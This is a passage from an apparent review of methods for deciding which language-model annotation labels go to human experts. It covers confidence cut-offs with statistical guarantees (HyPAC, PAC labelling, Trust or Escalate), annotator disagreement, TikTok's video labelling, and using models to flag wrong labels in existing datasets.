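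A project that tolerates 5% wrong labels could use the 90% cut-off for political bias but not for the other two tasks. The 95% cut-off meets that limit for all three, but on misinformation it leaves experts to review almost the whole dataset. The project could not tell from the scores alone which of these cases applied to its task. Dividing the errors by the coverage shows that 14 to 17% of the labels with scores above 90% were wrong.

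*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found much the same with Jev, a very cheap model newer than GPT-4o. On the median task, labels with a confidence of at least 90% covered 37.6% of items and were right 81.5% of the time, short of the researchers' goal of 85%. The 95% confidence interval for this accuracy runs from 69.1% to 89.7%, so they may have missed the goal by chance, but the whole interval lies below the 90% confidence cut-off.

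### Counting errors in a gold sample

With a gold sample, the project doesn't need to trust the score's numbers. Experts label, say, 500 comments drawn at random from the dataset, and the project compares their labels with the model's. It can then count the model's errors above any cut-off.

The cost rule depends on the comments near the cut-off. If 6 of the 50 gold comments scoring between 85% and 90% have wrong labels, p in that range is about 12%. That is more than 7%, so experts should read comments in that range and the project should check the next range up.

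Most published methods instead set a target for the average error, such as 5% of the dataset. This can lead to a different cut-off. The average may be well below 5% while one in five of the last labels accepted is wrong, and at the prices above, those labels are well worth reviewing. Targeting the average is probably more popular because an average is easier to explain to whoever will use the data.

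The simplest way to meet such a target is to pick the lowest cut-off at which the gold sample's error rate is below the target. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested this in *Trust or Escalate*, on a task where models judge which of two texts people would prefer. They repeated the test 1,000 times, each time with a new gold sample of 500 items, and checked how often the accepted judgements reached the target for agreement with people.

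| How the cut-off was chosen | Summaries, 90% target | Chatbot answers, 85% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, trusting its score | 89.6% coverage, target met in 42.0% of runs | 95.2% coverage, 0.1% of runs |
| GPT-4-turbo, gold sample without a margin | 57.7% coverage, 47.5% of runs | 60.9% coverage, 54.4% of runs |
| Three models, gold sample with a margin | 55.7% coverage, 90.8% of runs | 63.2% coverage, 91.0% of runs |

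Without a safety margin, the cut-off chosen from the gold sample worked about half the time. We would expect this because the procedure picks a cut-off at which the sample only just passes, and the true error rate is about as likely to be above the sample's figure as below it. Adding the margin reduced coverage only slightly on the summaries. Coverage rose on the chatbot answers, though the last row also uses a different set of models.

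### HyPAC and its two cut-offs

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, combine a safety margin with a choice between two models. Labels can come from a fast model, a slower model that reasons in writing before it answers, or a human expert. Each comment has an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. Comments up to the lower cut-off keep the fast model's label, those between the cut-offs get the reasoning model's label, and the rest go to an expert. The project finds the cut-offs in four steps:

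1. Run both models on the gold sample and have experts label it. (Zeng and colleagues had experts label a random 90% of it and gave each error slightly more weight to make up for the rest.)
2. Take a pair of cut-offs, work out which source would label each gold comment, and count the wrong labels. Comments that go to an expert count as right.
3. Turn this count into an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true error rate should exceed for at most 5% of gold samples.
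4. Do this for every pair on a grid, discard the pairs whose bound is above the target, and keep the cheapest of the others.

When experts label the whole gold sample, the bound is

r + 1.645 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

where r is the share of wrong labels in the sample and n is its size. The number 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability below 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.

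With 500 gold comments and a target of 5%, 12 wrong labels give an r of 2.4% and a bound of 2.4% + 1.645 × 0.68% = 3.5%, which passes. With 20 wrong labels, r is 4% and the bound is 4% + 1.645 × 0.88% = 5.4%, which fails because the bound exceeds the target even though r is below it.

Now suppose that a label costs $0.001 from the fast model, $0.01 from the reasoning model and $0.50 from an expert. Three of the pairs on the grid might look like this:

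| Cut-offs | Share for fast model / reasoning model / expert | Wrong gold labels | Bound | Cost per 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.30 | 40% / 20% / 40% | 12 | 3.5% | $202 |
| 0.10 and 0.40 | 40% / 30% / 30% | 17 | 4.7% | $153 |
| 0.20 and 0.40 | 55% / 15% / 30% | 20 | 5.4% | $152 |

The project would choose cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.40. At these prices, nearly all the money goes to experts, so the upper cut-off matters far more than the lower one.

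The formula is an approximation, and it is poor for small samples. If the model makes no errors on 50 gold-labelled comments, the bound is exactly 0%, although a model with a 5% error rate would make no errors on such a sample about 8% of the time. Even with 500 comments, 18 errors give a bound of 4.97%, which passes a 5% target, while an exact calculation gives about 5.3%. Zeng and colleagues saw this effect in their tests, where the 95th percentile of the error was sometimes above the target. They also tried three stricter bounds that hold for samples of any size, and the one that worked best is based on the mathematics of betting.

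The proof by Zeng and colleagues assumes that the reasoning model is at least as accurate as the fast one at every level of uncertainty, but their accuracy figures show only that it is more accurate on average. Searching over pairs of cut-offs is also riskier than searching over single cut-offs, because many pairs have a true error rate just above 5% and each could pass by luck. They argue that testing the pairs in a fixed order deals with this risk, but their order starts with the largest cut-offs and stops at the first pass, so several bad pairs may have a chance to pass before a good one is tested. A cautious project could check its chosen pair on a second gold sample.

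### How much HyPAC saves

The main result is a cost saving of 78.51% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with having experts answer everything. This used two small versions of Qwen3, one fast and one reasoning, and the average error was 4.0% against a target of 5%. The saving was 70.9% with only the fast model and experts, and 67.2% with only the reasoning model and experts.

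That figure covers only the 200 problems used for testing, not the 300 in the gold sample. If experts label all 300, the saving across the full 500 is about 31%. The gold sample would hardly affect the saving on a dataset of 100,000 items, so this matters mainly for small projects.

The reasoning model alone was also right on 96.0% of the problems, so accepting all its answers would have met the 5% error target without any experts. Knowing this, however, would have required a gold sample.

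Zeng and colleagues set the price of an expert at 32,768 generated tokens, the longest answer they allowed a model to give. At the rate they list for a larger pair of models, that is about 0.2 yuan, or three US cents. Real experts cost far more, so at realistic prices the models would make up a smaller share of the bill and the percentage saved would be higher. The low price also helps explain some of the negative results. On a set of logic puzzles, two Llama-based models were right only 13.2% and 34.8% of the time. The project had to pay for the models and then for experts on most of the puzzles, so HyPAC cost 20% more than experts alone.

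Zeng and colleagues also compared two uncertainty scores, one from the average probability of the tokens in the answer and one from the model's stated confidence, averaged over ten requests. The token score saved more on most datasets and varied less. On programming tasks it saved 86.5%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, against 70.6% and 35 points for stated confidence. On logic puzzles, with the fast Qwen model and experts, the token score saved 43.8% and stated confidence only 1.1%, even though stated confidence was no worse calibrated for that model. The gap is probably due to how well each score ranks the answers. All five datasets test knowledge, reasoning or programming, so the token score might not be the better one for harassment.

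### Errors among all labels and among accepted labels

HyPAC counts errors as a share of all items, including those that experts labelled. In the first row of the table above, 300 comments (60%) keep a model's label, and all 12 errors are among them. The error rate is therefore 2.4% overall but 4% among the accepted labels.

PAC labelling, a method from Candès and colleagues, sets a single cut-off. It works from the most confident labels towards the most doubtful until the upper bound on the dataset's error exceeds the target, then sends everything from that point on to experts. With a 5% target, the method could accept 13.8% of GPT-4o's labels for political bias, 28.1% for global warming and 18.1% for misinformation without expert review. In 95% of runs, the dataset's error stayed below 4.1%, 4.6% and 3.8% respectively.

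Those savings are modest, and the bias result shows how little an overall error target can require. Because the target covers the whole dataset, it allows a higher error rate among the accepted model labels when experts label a larger share. Here only 13.8% of the dataset has a model's label, so a 5% target allows up to 36% of those labels to be wrong. Without any selection, 37.7% of GPT-4o's labels were wrong. The scores did better than the target required, but a nearly useless score could also have met it.

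Adding a second model helped much more than adjusting the cut-off in any way. Candès and colleagues trained a router on expert-labelled articles to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article, together with a new uncertainty score. Coverage rose to 41.6%, from 13.8% with GPT-4o alone and 8.4% with Claude alone. Unlike HyPAC, this router can be used even when neither model is consistently better than the other.

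Jung and colleagues bound the error among accepted labels only. They use an exact calculation instead of the normal approximation, start with the strictest cut-off and loosen it until just before the bound fails. For the pair with 12 errors among 300 accepted comments, even the approximate formula gives an upper bound of 5.9%, so the cut-offs that pass HyPAC's test at 3.5% would fail this one. Jung and colleagues also try cheap models first and pass an item on only if the model isn't confident enough, so GPT-4-turbo made 17.5% of the judgements on chatbot answers. Items that no model is confident about get no label, and a labelling project would send them to experts.

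Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) reach a similar goal in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* by comparing each new label with the model's known mistakes on gold-labelled data. They calculate what share of those mistakes had lower uncertainty than the new label. If only 2% did, the new label is probably right, because the model's mistakes rarely have such low uncertainty.

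Suppose a project has 10,000 comments, and the gold sample suggests that about 1,000 of the model's labels are wrong. If the project accepts every label whose share is at most 20%, it should let through about 200 of those errors. If 5,000 labels pass, the error rate among them is about 4%, which is within a 5% target. On a set of hard mathematics problems with a 5% target, 4.72% of the answers accepted by this method were wrong, compared with 11.32% for the method Huang and colleagues compared it with. Their bound holds on average over many repetitions, so the error rate on a single dataset can still exceed it.

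| Method | Errors counted as a share of | What the guarantee promises |
|---|---|---|
| HyPAC | all items | below target for 95% of gold samples |
| PAC labelling | all items in one fixed dataset | below target in 95% of runs |
| Trust or Escalate | accepted items | below target for 90% of gold samples |
| Huang and colleagues | accepted items | below target on average |

The percentages are the settings used in the tests, and a project can choose others. If a project will only use the dataset as a whole, the overall error may be enough. Anyone who wants to know how far to trust a label no human has read needs the error among accepted labels.

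### Expert errors and changing data

All four methods treat the expert's label as the truth. If experts are wrong on 2% of the comments they read, and they read 40% of the dataset, the overall error rises by 0.8 points, from 2.4% to 3.2%. Errors in the gold sample are worse, because no bound can account for a mistake that the expert and the model share. If both miss the sarcasm about the six-year-old, the comparison counts the label as right.

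*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which describes a similar three-way system in use at an e-commerce business, makes the same assumption and acknowledges that human labels can be inconsistent. Chew and Williams (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. An adjudicator checks some of the human labels, and the method uses these cases to correct for errors in the others. In tests with simulated data and partly simulated Wikipedia data, this reduced the error of statistical estimates by 10 to 17% compared with using the adjudicated labels alone. The method corrects the conclusions of an analysis but doesn't set a cut-off for review.

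The gold sample must also resemble the data that the cut-off will apply to. This is easy for a fixed dataset, since the project can draw the sample from it at random. It is harder for a website that keeps receiving comments, because people start to insult each other in new ways that an older sample doesn't include.

Zeng and colleagues tested such a change by setting the cut-offs on ordinary photographs and applying them to photographs with altered brightness. The error stayed between 4.1% and 4.5%, against a target of 5%, while the saving fell from 41% for the mildest change to 21% for the strongest. Jung and colleagues used their judges to compare answers from chatbots that were absent from the gold sample, and still met the target in more than 90% of runs. Both results are only partly reassuring. The falling saving suggests that the image models became less confident as the photographs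 got harder, so more of them went to experts. If a model confidently labelled a new kind of insult as friendly, those insults would not go to experts.

In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) adjust the cut-off as comments arrive. They aim to keep the share of the model's errors that no expert sees at a target, for example 10%. Experts read every comment below the confidence cut-off and a random sample of the rest, say 5%. With these figures and a step size of 0.01, an error found in the random sample raises the cut-off by 0.17, while an error found below the cut-off lowers it by 0.001. The first change is much larger because each error in the sample stands for about 20 that nobody checked.

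This method assumes nothing about future comments, but it still needs experts who are always right. It can also be slow. With the same settings, the share of missed errors is guaranteed to be within 120/N of 10%, where N is the number of errors the model has made. A guarantee of one percentage point therefore requires 12,000 errors. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when errors are rare, and they propose a different error measure for that case.

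### Groups within the average

An average can also hide a group of items on which the model does badly. Candès and colleagues discuss a model that is overconfident on one group of items and underconfident on another, which makes experts read many labels that were already right. They adjust the scores separately for each group, which requires someone to know or guess which groups matter. When they grouped news articles by the political leaning of their source, coverage rose from 13.7% to 16.7%.

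Suppose that 100 of 10,000 comments are politely sarcastic and the model confidently mislabels all of them. This adds only one percentage point to the overall error rate, so the dataset can still meet a 5% target. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate within a group such as polite sarcasm is below 5%, experts need to check at least 59 of its items and find no errors. Since only one comment in a hundred is politely sarcastic, a random gold sample would need about 5,900 comments, rather than 500, to include 59 politely sarcastic ones.

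## Which cases are sent to human experts in practice?

A cut-off on the model's confidence score sends the lowest-scoring labels to experts. Real projects also have other reasons to pass an item to a human (escalation), and an expert's label isn't always the right response to uncertainty.

### Grounds for escalation

Routing cases to experts by low confidence is the easiest method to automate, since the confidence score comes with the label. Routing by disagreement takes more work because it needs a second opinion, but it can send the comment about the six-year-old to an expert even when the model labels it harmless with 93% confidence.

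High stakes can justify a review even when the label is probably right. The cost rule sets a stricter cut-off for a label that gets someone banned from a website than for a label on one of 100,000 training comments.

Unfamiliar items, such as newly invented insults, are the hardest to catch because the model may be confident about them too. A cautious project can send every comment of a new kind to experts until it has enough of their labels to check the model's accuracy on that kind, but only after someone notices that the kind is new.

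### One score, three causes of doubt

Suppose three comments each get a confidence score of 60%. The first contains a regional slang word that the model can't interpret. In the second, an editor quotes an insult to report the person who wrote it, and the guideline doesn't mention quotations. The third reads "You must have a lot of free time", which some people take as an insult and others as friendly teasing, even when they know the context and the guideline.

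An expert who knows the slang can settle the first comment. An expert can also label the quotation, but the next quoted insult will raise the same question, so the project should add a rule to the guideline. An expert can only add one more opinion on the remark about free time, so the project should record how many people chose each label. A single label would hide their disagreement.

A project that routes by score alone sends all three comments to the same expert and stores one label for each.

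In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for people and models that label chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. They separate mistakes in carrying out the task, vague wording in the policy, and real differences in values. They propose better training and quality control for the mistakes, clearer wording for the vague policy, and deliberation about the differences in values. They point out that a majority vote treats all three alike.

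They also admit that vague wording and differences in values are hard to separate. One policy they quote asks for answers that "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Making that more precise means deciding whose idea of freedom counts. To a lesser degree, clarifying the rule about quoted insults also means deciding what the website will tolerate.

### Rewriting a vague guideline

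If several models read the same guideline and label an item differently, the guideline may be at fault. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on transcripts of tutoring sessions in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*. Two experts had quickly drafted a codebook, a guideline that defines each label, then spent six months revising it in weekly meetings. He, Zhou and colleagues had six models label 6,595 utterances using the first draft.

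They measured disagreement as the entropy of the six votes divided by its maximum, which is 0 when all the models agree, 0.39 for a 3–3 split, and 1 when all six labels differ. They then tried three ways of using expert time on the disputed utterances, and a model revised the codebook each time. The table shows how often the models' labels matched the experts' with each codebook.

| Codebook | Accuracy |
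|---|---|
| Experts revised it over six months | 57.8% |
| Experts answered questions about the disputes (best version) | 60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed utterances and gave reasons | 64.9% |

In the third method, experts edited a model's proposed revisions. Labelling with reasons took a few hours of expert time and did best, perhaps because experts find it easier to judge a real case than to state a general rule.

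A model wrote the new codebook and models used it, so it may suit models without being better for people. At 64.9% accuracy, about a third of the labels are wrong. Still, expert input mattered, because two automatic methods that revised the codebook without expert labels made it worse than the first draft.

### When a hundred people disagree

ChaosNLI, a 2020 dataset, shows how annotators disagree when a project has the budget to measure disagreement properly. Each item has a short context and a statement, and annotators decide whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Researchers still use the dataset, for example in *SHALA-LLM* (2026), which deals with ambiguous labels in model training.

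*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 items from two older datasets. Only three of the five original annotators had agreed on each item. The new labels came from crowd workers screened with an entry test and gold questions.

| Context | Statement | First five labels | Hundred new labels |
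|---|---|---|---|
| A person glides under a huge parachute at sunrise | The person is falling to safety | 3 correct, 2 neither | 50 correct, 50 neither |
| A woman sits on a bench wearing headphones | She is listening to music | 3 correct, 2 neither | 7 correct, 93 neither |
| A man sees someone cocking a pair of pistols | He saw the other preparing to fire | 3 neither, 2 correct | 94 correct, 5 neither, 1 incorrect |

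With five labels each, the parachute and headphones examples look equally doubtful. When a hundred people label them, almost everyone agrees that headphones don't prove there is music, so the old majority label was wrong. People still disagree about whether gliding under a parachute means falling to safety, so an expert would be taking a side rather than correcting an error.

The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the items from one dataset and 32% of those from the other. These items were unusually hard, so the rate for ordinary data is much lower.

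To check whether the even splits were noise, Nie and colleagues asked a different hundred people about 200 items from each dataset. The second group chose the same majority label as the first on 94% of the items from one dataset and 86% from the other, and the spread of its answers was very similar. A 50–50 split among a hundred people is therefore a fairly stable property of the item, at least for that population of workers.

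Disagreement between people affects how we count a model's errors. The language models of 2020 were right on about 90% of the items where people agreed most and about 50% where they agreed least. Those models are out of date, but the problem remains. If the gold label for the parachute is "correct", a model that answers "neither" is marked wrong even though half of people agree with it.

Nie and colleagues paid up to 50 cents for ten labels, so a hundred labels for one item cost about $5. Few projects could afford this for a whole dataset, but the expense might be reasonable for a few hundred items that experts have already failed to settle.

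### Telling the causes apart

It makes sense to fix the guideline first and then see what disagreement remains. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a pilot on about 50 items, which exposed gaps in the rules before five annotators labelled the real data. The paper treats the remaining disagreement as genuine, partly because all five annotators chose different labels on only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence, because a vague rule usually has two readings, which would produce 3–2 splits and hardly ever five different answers.

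Models can help find items on which people would disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human annotators and found that the models disagreed with people mostly on texts where people also disagreed with each other. The models also disagreed more with one another on those texts. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the text or the guideline, but it doesn't show which.

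A single model is a poorer guide to human disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that model judgements vary less than human ones. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that training models to reason towards checkable answers made them worse at predicting the spread of human labels where people disagreed a lot. This isn't very surprising, because such training rewards a model for finding one right answer.

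Oesterling and colleagues try to infer why annotators disagree from each annotator's past labels. Their method lists the concepts in each text, such as weapons or drugs, and fits simple rules that predict the annotator's labels from those concepts. If the rules predict that one annotator will label every text that mentions a weapon as unsafe and another won't, the policy may need to be clearer about weapons. The rules predicted the labels of model annotators with more than 80% accuracy. Someone still has to decide whether a difference in rules reflects a misunderstanding or a difference in values.

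### TikTok's video labels

TikTok labels about 200,000 videos a day for problems such as clickbait, to measure how common each problem is and to train its moderation models. A separate system, with its own reviews and appeals, decides whether to hide or remove a video, so a wrong label does less direct harm than a wrong removal.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, describe how the company added a model to this work. Previously, one person labelled each video for straightforward problems like clickbait. Now the process has four steps:

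1. The model estimates the probability that the video breaks the rule.
2. If the probability is above an upper cut-off or below a lower one, the model's label stands.
3. Otherwise, a person labels the video. If that person agrees with the model, the label stands.
4. If they disagree, a second person decides.

Suppose the cut-offs are 5% and 95%. A video at 97% is labelled clickbait and one at 2% is labelled not clickbait, without a person watching either. A video at 60% goes to a person for review.

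For harder problems, such as sexually suggestive content, two people used to label every video, and a third decided if they differed. The model now replaces one of the first two, so a person still labels every video, however confident the model is, and a second person decides only if the first disagrees with the model. This catches the model's confident errors as long as the first person labels the video correctly. Chen and colleagues decided against replacing more people with a second model because it would usually give the same label as the first.

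Quality-control staff check a sample of the accepted model labels, at the same rate as for human labels.

### What TikTok's savings include

Chen and colleagues report savings for three types of content. The last column is a recalculation, explained below the table.

| Type of content | Human labour saved | Cost saved with TikTok's own models | Cost saved if every video is charged |
|---|---|---|---|
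| Sexually suggestive | 27% | 25% | 20% |
| Clickbait | 52% | 48% | 45% |
| Promotional | 85% | 79% | 78% |

A label from TikTok's own models costs 6.8% as much as a human one. The reported savings match a calculation that includes this cost only for the videos the model labels in place of a human. But the model has to score every video to identify its high-confidence labels, so the last column includes the cost for all of them. With commercial models, which cost 34 to 51% as much as human labelling, the reported saving of 13 to 18% on sexually suggestive videos would become a loss of 7 to 24%.

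The labour figures are probably too high as well. Chen and colleagues define labour saved as the largest share of videos that the model can label while overall quality stays at least as good as with people alone. This definition leaves out the work of the second person in step 4. If the first person disagreed with the model on a quarter of the 48% of clickbait videos that still need review, the extra work would reduce the saving from 52% to 40%.

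Matching human quality is also not very demanding here, because the human labels on sexually suggestive videos had an F1 score of only 0.73. Chen and colleagues tried many pairs of cut-offs and found that the best pair would let the model label 38.2% of these videos at that quality, which they call a theoretical saving. It isn't clear how this figure relates to the reported 27%, because the calculation uses the four-step process above, while they describe sexually suggestive content as a case for two annotators.

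All these figures come from TikTok's own staff, and the videos are on internal systems, so outsiders can't easily repeat the tests. The largest saving is also for promotional videos, the only one of the four content types missing from the main accuracy comparison. The paper is good evidence that a large company finds this arrangement worth using, but much weaker evidence of how many wrong labels it lets through.

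### A slower model for uncertain videos

Chen and colleagues also tested a cheaper step before human review, in which a slower agent relabels the videos that the fast model is unsure about. The agent is a model that can look up labelled examples, read longer definitions of a rule and zoom in on part of a frame. These are the accuracies on test sets with roughly equal numbers of violations and harmless videos:

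| Labeller | Sexually suggestive | Poor quality | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model | 71.0% | 93.9% | 65.6% |
| Agent | 79.0% | 86.8% | 74.2% |
| Fast model, with the agent on uncertain videos | 82.4% | 96.0% | 78.4% |

The fast model and the agent together perform better than either alone, probably because the fast model was trained on millions of human labels and is quite reliable when its confidence is high. The agent then adds most on cases those labels don't cover well.

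The agent's tools address two of the causes of doubt. Labelled examples supply missing knowledge, and they raised accuracy on sexually suggestive videos from 71.3% to 78.1%. Longer definitions clarify vague rules. One rule about visible cleavage grew from 26 words to nearly a thousand. Adding such definitions raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, but it helped the agent find more of the violations while also causing more false alarms.

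Running the agent on all 200,000 videos would take 83.5 hours of computing a day on an H100, a high-end AI chip, compared with 11.1 hours for the fast model. If 30% of videos were uncertain, running the fast model on every video and the agent only on the uncertain ones would take about 36 hours. People take 35 to 80 seconds per video, or roughly 1,950 to 4,470 hours for all 200,000, so the agent's extra computing time is small compared with the human time saved if it spares even a modest share of reviews.

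### Forty doubtful items and 24 random ones

The company Banting Health AI used a model to settle disagreements when it built a gold set from clinical-trial protocols, the long documents that set out how a trial will run. The set was for testing the system described in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, 2026), which extracts facts such as doses and visit schedules.

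A human annotator, GPT-4o and Claude 3 each extracted the facts from 23 protocols. GPT-5 then received the protocol and the three versions in random order, with their sources hidden. It picked one or wrote its own, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. Two experts split the 40 lowest-scoring items between them and upheld GPT-5's decision on 35. Both experts also read 24 random items from the rest and upheld its decision on all of them.

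Babaeipour and colleagues conclude that their method is about as accurate as having two people annotate everything independently. They didn't make that comparison, and 24 items are too few to support the conclusion. If 11.7% of the remaining items were wrong, a random sample of 24 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. The true error rate among the remaining items could therefore be close to the 12.5% that the experts found among the items with the lowest confidence.

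For the same reason, we can't be sure that low-confidence items were wrong more often, though the scores may well have been useful. The sample is so small that if errors were equally common in both groups, all five would still fall among the 40 doubtful items about 9% of the time. The review also covered a fixed number of items instead of everything below a tested cut-off. One in eight of the 40 was wrong, so the next 40 probably contained errors too.

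### Search questions and simulated reviewers

*Reliable Annotations with Less Effort* (Tavakoli and Zamani, 2025) combined confidence with a measure of disagreement. Its data came from search engines that respond to a vague query with a question and several options to click. Crowd workers had rated 1,034 of these questions and their options on a five-point scale for each of five criteria, such as overall quality and how well the options cover the query's possible meanings.

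Four models, including GPT-4o, rated the same items and stated their confidence. The project accepted the models' majority rating if their average confidence was high enough and their confidence scores were close together. For the preference task, the average had to be at least 90% and the standard deviation at most 14 points. Scores of 95, 90, 90 and 85 would pass. Scores of 100, 100, 100 and 60 have the same average but vary too much, so the item would go to a person.

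Tavakoli and Zamani chose the cut-offs on a 10% sample and report that human effort fell by 24 to 45% with no considerable loss of quality. However, they simulated the human review by giving each item that needed a person the crowd's existing rating, then measured quality against those same ratings. Every reviewed item was therefore right by definition, and all the errors must be among the items accepted without review.

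Their published error counts allow a rough estimate of how bad the accepted ratings were:

| Task | Effort saved | Ratings accepted | Final ratings that differ from the crowd's | Share of accepted ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 45% | 465 | 239 | 51% |
| Quality | 26% | 269 | 143 | 53% |
| Coverage | 26% | 269 | 192 | 71% |
| Diversity | 24% | 248 | 169 | 68% |
| Order of options | 30% | 310 | 185 | 60% |

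On every task, more than half of the accepted ratings were wrong. Most of these were only one point off, which is much less serious than a wrong yes-or-no label. But on coverage, the best single model differed from the crowd on about 61% of all items, so accepting only high-confidence ratings seems to have been no better than accepting ratings at random.

One likely reason is that the second condition compares the models' confidence rather than their ratings. Four models that give four different ratings, each with 90% confidence, would meet it. The models are also old, and current ones would probably do better. The quality measure would still hide their errors, because the overall figure improves whenever more items go to the simulated reviewers.

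Some of the difficult items may not have had a right answer. For the query "iphone screen repair", the models gave different answers about whether the Apple store, a nearby service centre or a mail-in repair should come first. The best order depends on where people live and how much they want to spend. The dataset's ratings came from a majority vote of three crowd workers, too few to show whether people mostly agree or are evenly split.

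## How well does a language model find wrong labels?

People who use labelled datasets want to know which labels are wrong. Having experts relabel everything would cost about as much as building the dataset again. A language model can check every item cheaply and give experts a much shorter list to review. The list is useful if it contains most of the real errors and not too many correct labels. Whether it does depends heavily on how common errors are in the dataset.

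### Flagging by disagreement

Usually, the model labels each item without seeing the existing label and gives a confidence score. If the two labels match, the existing one stands. If they differ and the model's confidence is above a cut-off, the item is flagged for expert review.

Suppose crowd workers have labelled the comment about the six-year-old "not harassment", and the project sends a comment to an expert if the model is more than 90% confident that the crowd's label is wrong. A model that recognises the sarcasm might answer "harassment" with 96% confidence, and an expert would then read the comment. If the model's confidence were only 55%, the project would keep the crowd's label. High confidence therefore sends a comment to an expert here, whereas in routing it means that no expert reads the comment.

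Projects apply this rule differently. For *LAMUS* (2026), a collection of sentences from Texas criminal cases, researchers flagged a sentence if a GPT model disagreed with the annotator or if the model's confidence in another label passed a threshold. They then reread each flagged sentence in its full legal context. Other projects show the model the existing label and ask how likely that label is to be wrong.

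### Why most flags can be false alarms

If 500 of a dataset's 10,000 labels are wrong, a model that flags 80% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones will flag 400 wrong labels and 950 right ones. Only about 30% of those 1,350 flags are real errors, and 100 wrong labels remain unflagged.

The share of flags that are real errors is the reviewer's precision:

precision = (e × h) / (e × h + (1 − e) × f)

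Here e is the share of labels that are wrong, h is the share of wrong labels that the model flags (its recall), and f is the share of right labels that it flags. The same reviewer does very differently as e changes:

| Wrong labels among 10,000 | Flags | Real errors among the flags | Precision | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,070 | 80 | 7% | 20 |
| 500 | 1,350 | 400 | 30% | 100 |
| 2,000 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 67% | 400 |
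| 4,200 | 3,940 | 3,360 | 85% | 840 |

The last row is plausible. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports errors in about 42% of the items checked from two datasets that test whether models can translate sentences into formal logic.

A precision of 30% is still useful to experts, who would find about 400 errors in the 1,350 flagged labels but only about 68 in 1,350 chosen at random. But it is a strong reason not to let the model change labels by itself. If there are two possible labels, switching every flagged label would fix 400 and make 950 correct labels wrong, raising the number of wrong labels in the dataset from 500 to 1,050.

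Published precision figures need the same caution. *Adjudicator* (2025) tested a single language model on 1,000 product-category labels, half of them wrong. The model found 38% of the errors with a precision of 66%, so it also flagged about 20% of the correct labels. In our dataset, where 5% of labels are wrong, the same model would find 190 errors among about 2,050 flags, a precision of 9%.

### GPT-4 and PaLM2 on four datasets

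In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) tested flagging on 160 items from each of four datasets about factual consistency (whether a text agrees with its source). Their reviewer was an ensemble of GPT-4 and PaLM2, an older Google model, each run with four differently worded prompts. They averaged the eight probabilities for each label, chose the label with the higher average, and used that average as the confidence score.

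Two of the researchers acted as experts and labelled the items on which the ensemble disagreed with the original label. They saw neither label, worked separately at first, and then discussed their differences. The last column of the table gives the errors as a share of the disagreements.

| Dataset | Task | Items with a disagreement | Items with a wrong original label | Share of disagreements that were errors |
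|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | fact-checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

In one obvious labelling error from BEGIN, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text to be checked is "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent". The ensemble gave "consistent" a probability of 98%, and the experts also judged the text consistent.

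Slightly under half of the disagreements were label errors. The share was highest in BEGIN, which had the most errors, and lowest in PAWS, which had the fewest, as the base-rate formula predicts. The shares may be slightly too high, because the experts labelled 222 items but the table implies only 182 disagreements.

The ensemble's flags were more reliable when its confidence was higher. When it was more than 95% confident in a different label, over two-thirds of the original labels were wrong. But a 95% cut-off would miss some real errors. For example, one MNBM summary garbled a story about a 15-year-old who drove a tractor as a taxi for his drunk friends into "driving a taxi on a night taxi". The original label was "consistent", and the ensemble was only 81% confident that this label was wrong.

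Larger ensembles were better than smaller ones at finding wrong labels, and their results varied less. Single models showed the same broad link between confidence and precision, though the link was weaker for some, such as Mistral 7B.

The experts never looked at items on which the ensemble agreed with the original label, so the error rates omit any wrong labels that the ensemble agreed with. Nahum and colleagues also ran a test without this gap on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries that both crowd workers and experts had already rated from 1 to 5. They treated the crowd's ratings as the labels to check and looked at those that differed from the models' ratings by more than one point. The models' ratings were closer to the experts' more often than the crowd's were, at every level of confidence. This is good evidence that models can improve on crowd ratings, at least for summaries.

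### Experts, crowd workers and models

Nahum and colleagues also compared how consistently each group labelled the factual-consistency items. They used Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Annotators | All items | Disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts, before discussion | – | 0.49 |
| Two experts, after discussion | – | 0.85 |
| Three crowd workers per item | 0.07 | 0.00 |
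| GPT-4 with four prompts | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| PaLM2 with four prompts | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Four different models | 0.52 | 0.39 |

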